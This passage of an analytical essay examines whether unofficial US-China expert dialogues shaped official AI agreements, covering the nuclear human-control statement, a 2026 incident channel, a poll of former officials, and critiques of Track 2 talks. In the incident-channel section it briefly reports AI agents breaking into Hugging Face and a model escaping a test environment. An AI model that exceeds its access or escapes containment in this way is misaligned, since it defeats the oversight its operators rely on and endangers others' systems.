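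Two days later Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting despite new friction over chips. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that agricultural trade was easier to advance than AI and semiconductor controls, and that the two sides might want to start with something easy. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it.

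The main reported result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi's call for human control makes this easier to believe, but Bessent is the only known source for the agreement. Neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

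It is unclear whether the November round took place. In an essay for the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described it as due that month. No published outcome was known by early December. The officials may have met without announcing it, treated the Shenzhen summit as the round, or delayed it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

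### Did unofficial talks make the nuclear statement possible?

Shanahan said the 2024 statement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" among experts on that very topic. NPR paraphrases him more weakly, as saying that informal discussions helped prepare the way for it. His own claim, that the statement would not have happened without the talks, is much harder to show.

Either dialogue could have influenced the agreement between Biden and Xi, since the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began in 2019 and the series that later met in Thailand had taken up AI by about 2018. But human control over the use of nuclear weapons was also official American policy well before the two leaders endorsed it. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Britain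 and France had made a similar commitment that year. In May 2024, shortly before the Geneva talks, the State Department official Paul Dean publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. By then Washington did not need experts to supply the principle, but it still needed China's agreement.

The experts and their governments could exchange ideas in several ways. American participants in the Thai series met Pentagon officials beforehand, and CISS, the Chinese host of the Brookings talks, does research for China's foreign ministry. Ideas could also pass from government into the dialogues. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation to the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, had been the Pentagon's top policy official when it published the 2022 review. When those delegates agreed that humans must make the final decision on nuclear weapons, the Americans were partly repeating their own government's position.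 No known public account identifies anyone who took the wording from a Track 2 meeting to Biden's or Xi's staff.

AI Safety in China instead credits the official talks, saying that the Geneva dialogue "produced" the nuclear agreement later that year, even though its publisher, Concordia AI, takes part in unofficial dialogues and had some reason to credit them. But the claim is one sentence in a newsletter about a different summit, and it comes with no evidence. Kimmel adds that the two governments set up a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. If so, officials had their own forum for preparing the agreement.

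These accounts can all be partly true. Years of expert talks could have made the subject familiar, officials could then have discussed it in Geneva, and a working group could have agreed on the wording of the sentence. How much the dialogues changed depends on what would have happened without the expert talks.

The statement was easy for both leaders to make. No president wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its own, and the promise required no inspections or changes to weapons. It also left both armed forces free to use AI in early warning and planning. Biden was about to leave office and had reason to want a result from his last meeting with Xi as president. This suggests that the two governments could have agreed on the statement without the unofficial dialogues.

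China's reasons for agreeing are less clear, and Shanahan's argument is strongest here. Chinese officials might have suspected that a proposal from Washington was meant to expose or restrict their nuclear forces. Experts who had discussed the matter for years could have explained to them what the Americans meant, and told the Americans which wording Beijing would accept. Sarah Beran's account shows that the Biden administration did use Track 2 this way on at least one other subject, the restoration of military talks.

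The evidence suggests that the dialogues probably helped, but not that the statement was "only possible" because of them. Because the American side had already adopted the principle, the most useful new evidence would be an account from a Chinese official who worked on the statement.

### Who thought of the incident channel?

Experts, including some who take part in the dialogues, had proposed something like the 2026 incident channel before the governments announced it.

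| Who proposed it | When | What they wanted | How the official channel compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates to the digital economy dialogue | October 2025 | Contact points that would survive a change of government | Nobody has announced who will staff it |
| Kyle Chan, Brookings | Early 2026 | A hotline for attacks whose origin is disguised | Bessent described alerts about a country's own models |
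| Xiao Qian, CISS | 12 May 2026 | Communication mechanisms for AI incidents, along with joint or parallel scenario exercises | Matches the first part in general terms |
| Cai Cuihong, Fudan University | 14 May 2026 | Incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning, on a reciprocal basis | Either government can alert the other |
| Jay Kimmel, former US diplomat | September 2026 | Direct conversations about incidents the governments had seen, and the lessons they drew | Covers alerts, but no exchange of lessons has been announced |

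The dialogues' early proposal of an AI channel is weak evidence that they influenced governments. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and anyone worried about misunderstandings between nuclear powers would think of one. Officials also had reason to act without expert advice after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and a Chinese model escaped from a British test environment that August. The same summit produced the plan for a memorandum on military crisis communications, so the AI channel may have been one part of a larger package.

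It is also hard to trace how the idea reached government. The United States proposed the alert system, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note that American officials announced plans for it before the two leaders met. Any decisive influence on the proposal was therefore probably on the American side, but two of the clearest earlier proposals came from Chinese scholars. The National Committee on US-China Relations had sent the digital economy delegates' text to government agencies, and Bessent chose to give his November speech to the committee. This shows that an organiser of unofficial talks had access to a senior official, but the speech came more than six weeks after the summit and is not evidence that the committee had given him the idea.

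Chinese experts may have made the American proposal easier to accept. Xiao had called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommended narrow measures where both countries clearly shared a risk. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called for official AI talks to resume. AI Safety in China says such views help shape the domestic debate but are not government policy.

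That debate does draw on international scientific work. On the day Trump's visit to Beijing began, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay on US-China relations. The essay cited the International AI Safety Report to show how quickly general-purpose AI was advancing, and used Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. The report is a scientific assessment, not a product of a Track 2 dialogue, but the citation is a rare visible sign that shared evidence can reach people close to the Chinese government.

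A better sign of influence would be a specific detail in the official channel that only a dialogue had worked out, because coincidence would then be a less likely explanation. For example, Kahl had suggested a way to check that a message on a crisis line is genuine, and the group that met in Thailand had drafted standards for how a country should investigate its own accidents. The public descriptions of the channel include neither idea.

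Those descriptions give little detail. EconoTimes found no public information on who would answer an alert, how serious an incident must be to trigger one, or what either government should do next. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a technical failure could still look like an attack. Chan proposes starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides discuss limited information, some of it already public, and gradually add more. The experts may have more influence over these details than over the decision to create a channel, because governments have to settle the details before the channel can work.

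It is unclear whether the dialogues influenced the November 2026 agreement on military AI. Sun Chenghao of CISS had wanted to build on the nuclear statement by bringing in more countries and adding more detailed rules. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi instead extended the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general. That is closer to the Brookings-Tsinghua delegates' position on human oversight of AI-enabled weapons than to Sun's proposal. But Xi's government had supported human control of weapons in other forums, and the principle is too general for anyone to tell where either leader got it.

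### Agreement outside the meeting rooms

Experts and governments can hold the same position after the dialogues because both already held it before them. In 2025, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues provided a way to check this by comparing more than 40 American and Chinese documents on AI. They read government policies and companies' governance documents in the original languages and sorted the contents with an adapted version of AGORA, an archive that classifies AI laws and policies. They then looked for overlap in the risks identified and the methods proposed for governing AI.

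Documents from both countries overlapped strongly or moderately on several subjects. They expressed concern about whether AI systems are reliable and whether people can understand how algorithms reach their results. They also supported involving many different groups in governance and using AI itself to improve safety.

Unlike a consensus statement, this evidence does not depend on whom an organiser invited. Governments and companies write most of their policies and documents for a domestic audience, so they have less reason to please foreigners in them. The comparison therefore makes it less likely that selective invitations alone produced the agreement in the dialogues.

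Existing overlap between the two countries' documents weakens the case that the dialogues changed anything, because the governments might have reached a later official agreement on a shared subject without Track 2. To detect influence, researchers would need to compare documents from before and after a dialogue and look for new ideas. They would also need to rule out other sources of those ideas, such as a summit or a widely reported accident.

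The overlap is easiest to find in general terms. Two governments can both ask for reliable AI when one is thinking of a chatbot that gives forbidden political answers and the other of a targeting system that misidentifies a truck. The comparison is also not fully independent of the dialogues, because Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. But readers can look up the documents, which they cannot do with a private conversation.

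### What Kimmel's poll can show

Kimmel's poll addresses a different problem, whether officials would find the experts' ideas usable. It included seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people from Track 2 or AI safety. They scored each of the twelve topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility and on value. Feasibility was the chance that talks between the governments could make meaningful progress, given the many ways such talks fail. Value was the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

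When Kimmel considered both scores, these topics did best:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats that current or near-future models might enable
- biosecurity controls on AI models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk.

He thinks the first three belong together because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly align. He suggests that a working group start by sharing information that neither government would lose much by revealing, then move on to closer cooperation.

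There were so few former officials that if one had scored a topic two points higher, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 of a point on a five-point scale. Small differences between topics therefore mean very little. The former officials' greater pessimism about feasibility is more believable because it appeared across nearly every topic, but the same few people rated all twelve topics, so the twelve results are not independent.

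Kimmel found the officials through his own contacts and referrals, so they may share opinions. Someone who thinks all talks with China are a mistake may also be less likely to know him or to answer. He took some of the topics from Siddiqui and colleagues' paper, so the list included subjects that researchers had already identified as promising. The officials were all American, so their feasibility scores partly reflect guesses about what Beijing would accept.

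The poll shows that at least some experienced negotiators value these topics but doubt that governments will make progress on them. It doesn't establish how common that view is or who is right. The former officials have seen talks collapse. Kimmel recalls major setbacks in relations after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet. This experience may make them realistic or lead them to underestimate how much recent AI incidents have changed both governments' interests. People in Track 2 have heard more current Chinese thinking, but usually from colleagues who chose to attend.

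Kimmel uses the poll to argue that AI safety experts should adapt their proposals to political conditions. His example is Plan A, a proposal under which countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He thinks Beijing might see such a deal as a covert attempt to contain China, and is reluctant to accept the openness that arms control requires. He notes that China is building up its nuclear forces instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. He bases this part of his argument on his reading of Chinese policy, not on the poll.

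### The case against unofficial talks

Critics point out that delegates have no authority and can spend days agreeing on a sentence that no ministry will adopt. Their freedom to test ideas is useful only if someone in government is interested in the result. Chan accepts much of this criticism. He told the Brookings audience that official talks matter because they show that China's leaders have given a "green light from the top".

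Kimmel would remedy this by bringing the experts closer to the negotiators. After the May summit, the US government asked for public comments on the Board of Trade, a new body for managing trade between the two countries. He wants the government to do the same for AI by asking companies and researchers which safety efforts would fail without the other government's help. Officials would still make the decisions. This could give negotiators technical knowledge they lack, and companies might be more willing to contribute if they knew what the government wanted. Public comments would be less useful for the sensitive ideas that people now raise in private.

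A second criticism is that the Chinese delegates may only repeat their government's positions. Some of what they say is close to the official line. Cai, for instance, insists that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules defined by the United States. Hearing this before negotiations begin can still help an American learn what Beijing will tolerate. The problem is serious only if the American mistakes the official line for independent opinion and reports it home as evidence of a debate inside China.

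There are also signs that the delegates' views change. Shanahan told NPR that he was hearing Chinese participants admit for the first time that their country was behind in some areas of AI but say the subject was too important not to discuss. Zhao called for renewed official talks four months before the leaders agreed to hold them. Outsiders cannot tell whether he helped change the policy or was preparing foreigners for a decision officials had already made. Either way, his remarks would have been useful to an American trying to predict what China would do.

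Some American critics go further and argue that Beijing uses talks to gain time, since China gives up little in them and long negotiations can delay measures it opposes. Kimmel takes this argument seriously but says both governments may want to talk without acting. A dialogue can give leaders an achievement to list after a summit, make a country look like a "responsible power", or put off binding rules.

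He thinks these dangers call for choosing subjects carefully rather than ending the talks. He sees no chance of agreement on censorship, but the United States can respond with its own policies. The events of November partly support his view on delay. Washington tightened its chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen summit, so the prospect of talks did not stop it from acting in that case. Trump's opposition to global AI rules also makes it hard to blame China alone for the lack of binding limits.

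Former officials also reply that talking to China serves American security. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports their argument that AI safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument should appeal to people who distrust China, but Beijing gains the same kind of insight into the United States. The argument is also awkward to make in public, because Chinese experts already worry that joint safety work could become a cover for spying.

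The criticism that best fits the official record is that governments can agree on the same words but mean different things by them. Kimmel's example is a 2015 promise that neither government would support the theft of trade secrets through hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Neither side trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement was short-lived. A promise to report "serious" AI incidents could fail in the same way if each government decides for itself what is serious.

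The two governments also use different names for the new dialogue, which Beijing calls the China-US AI Dialogue and the White House calls the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers usually reserve that term for AI far more capable than people, but the Trump administration applies it to AI in general. An official reading the American text could reasonably wonder whether the incident channel covers an ordinary AI agent that hacks a hospital.

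Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement leaves a larger ambiguity about which military decisions humans must be involved in. If the rule covers "any military decisions" made by AI, a defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles might break the agreement. If it covers only "major military actions", the gun is probably acceptable, but someone has to decide whether sinking a small patrol boat is major. "Involved" is just as vague, since it could mean approving each strike or only switching the system on.

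The Brookings and CISS delegations could reply to this criticism that they wrote their glossaries to find such differences. Negotiators could use the entries on human control to ask each other whether an officer must confirm every target. There is no public sign that Bessent or his Chinese counterparts did so. Leaders may also prefer a vague phrase when a precise one would prevent agreement. This can be a sensible start if officials settle the meaning before a ship's captain has to rely on it.
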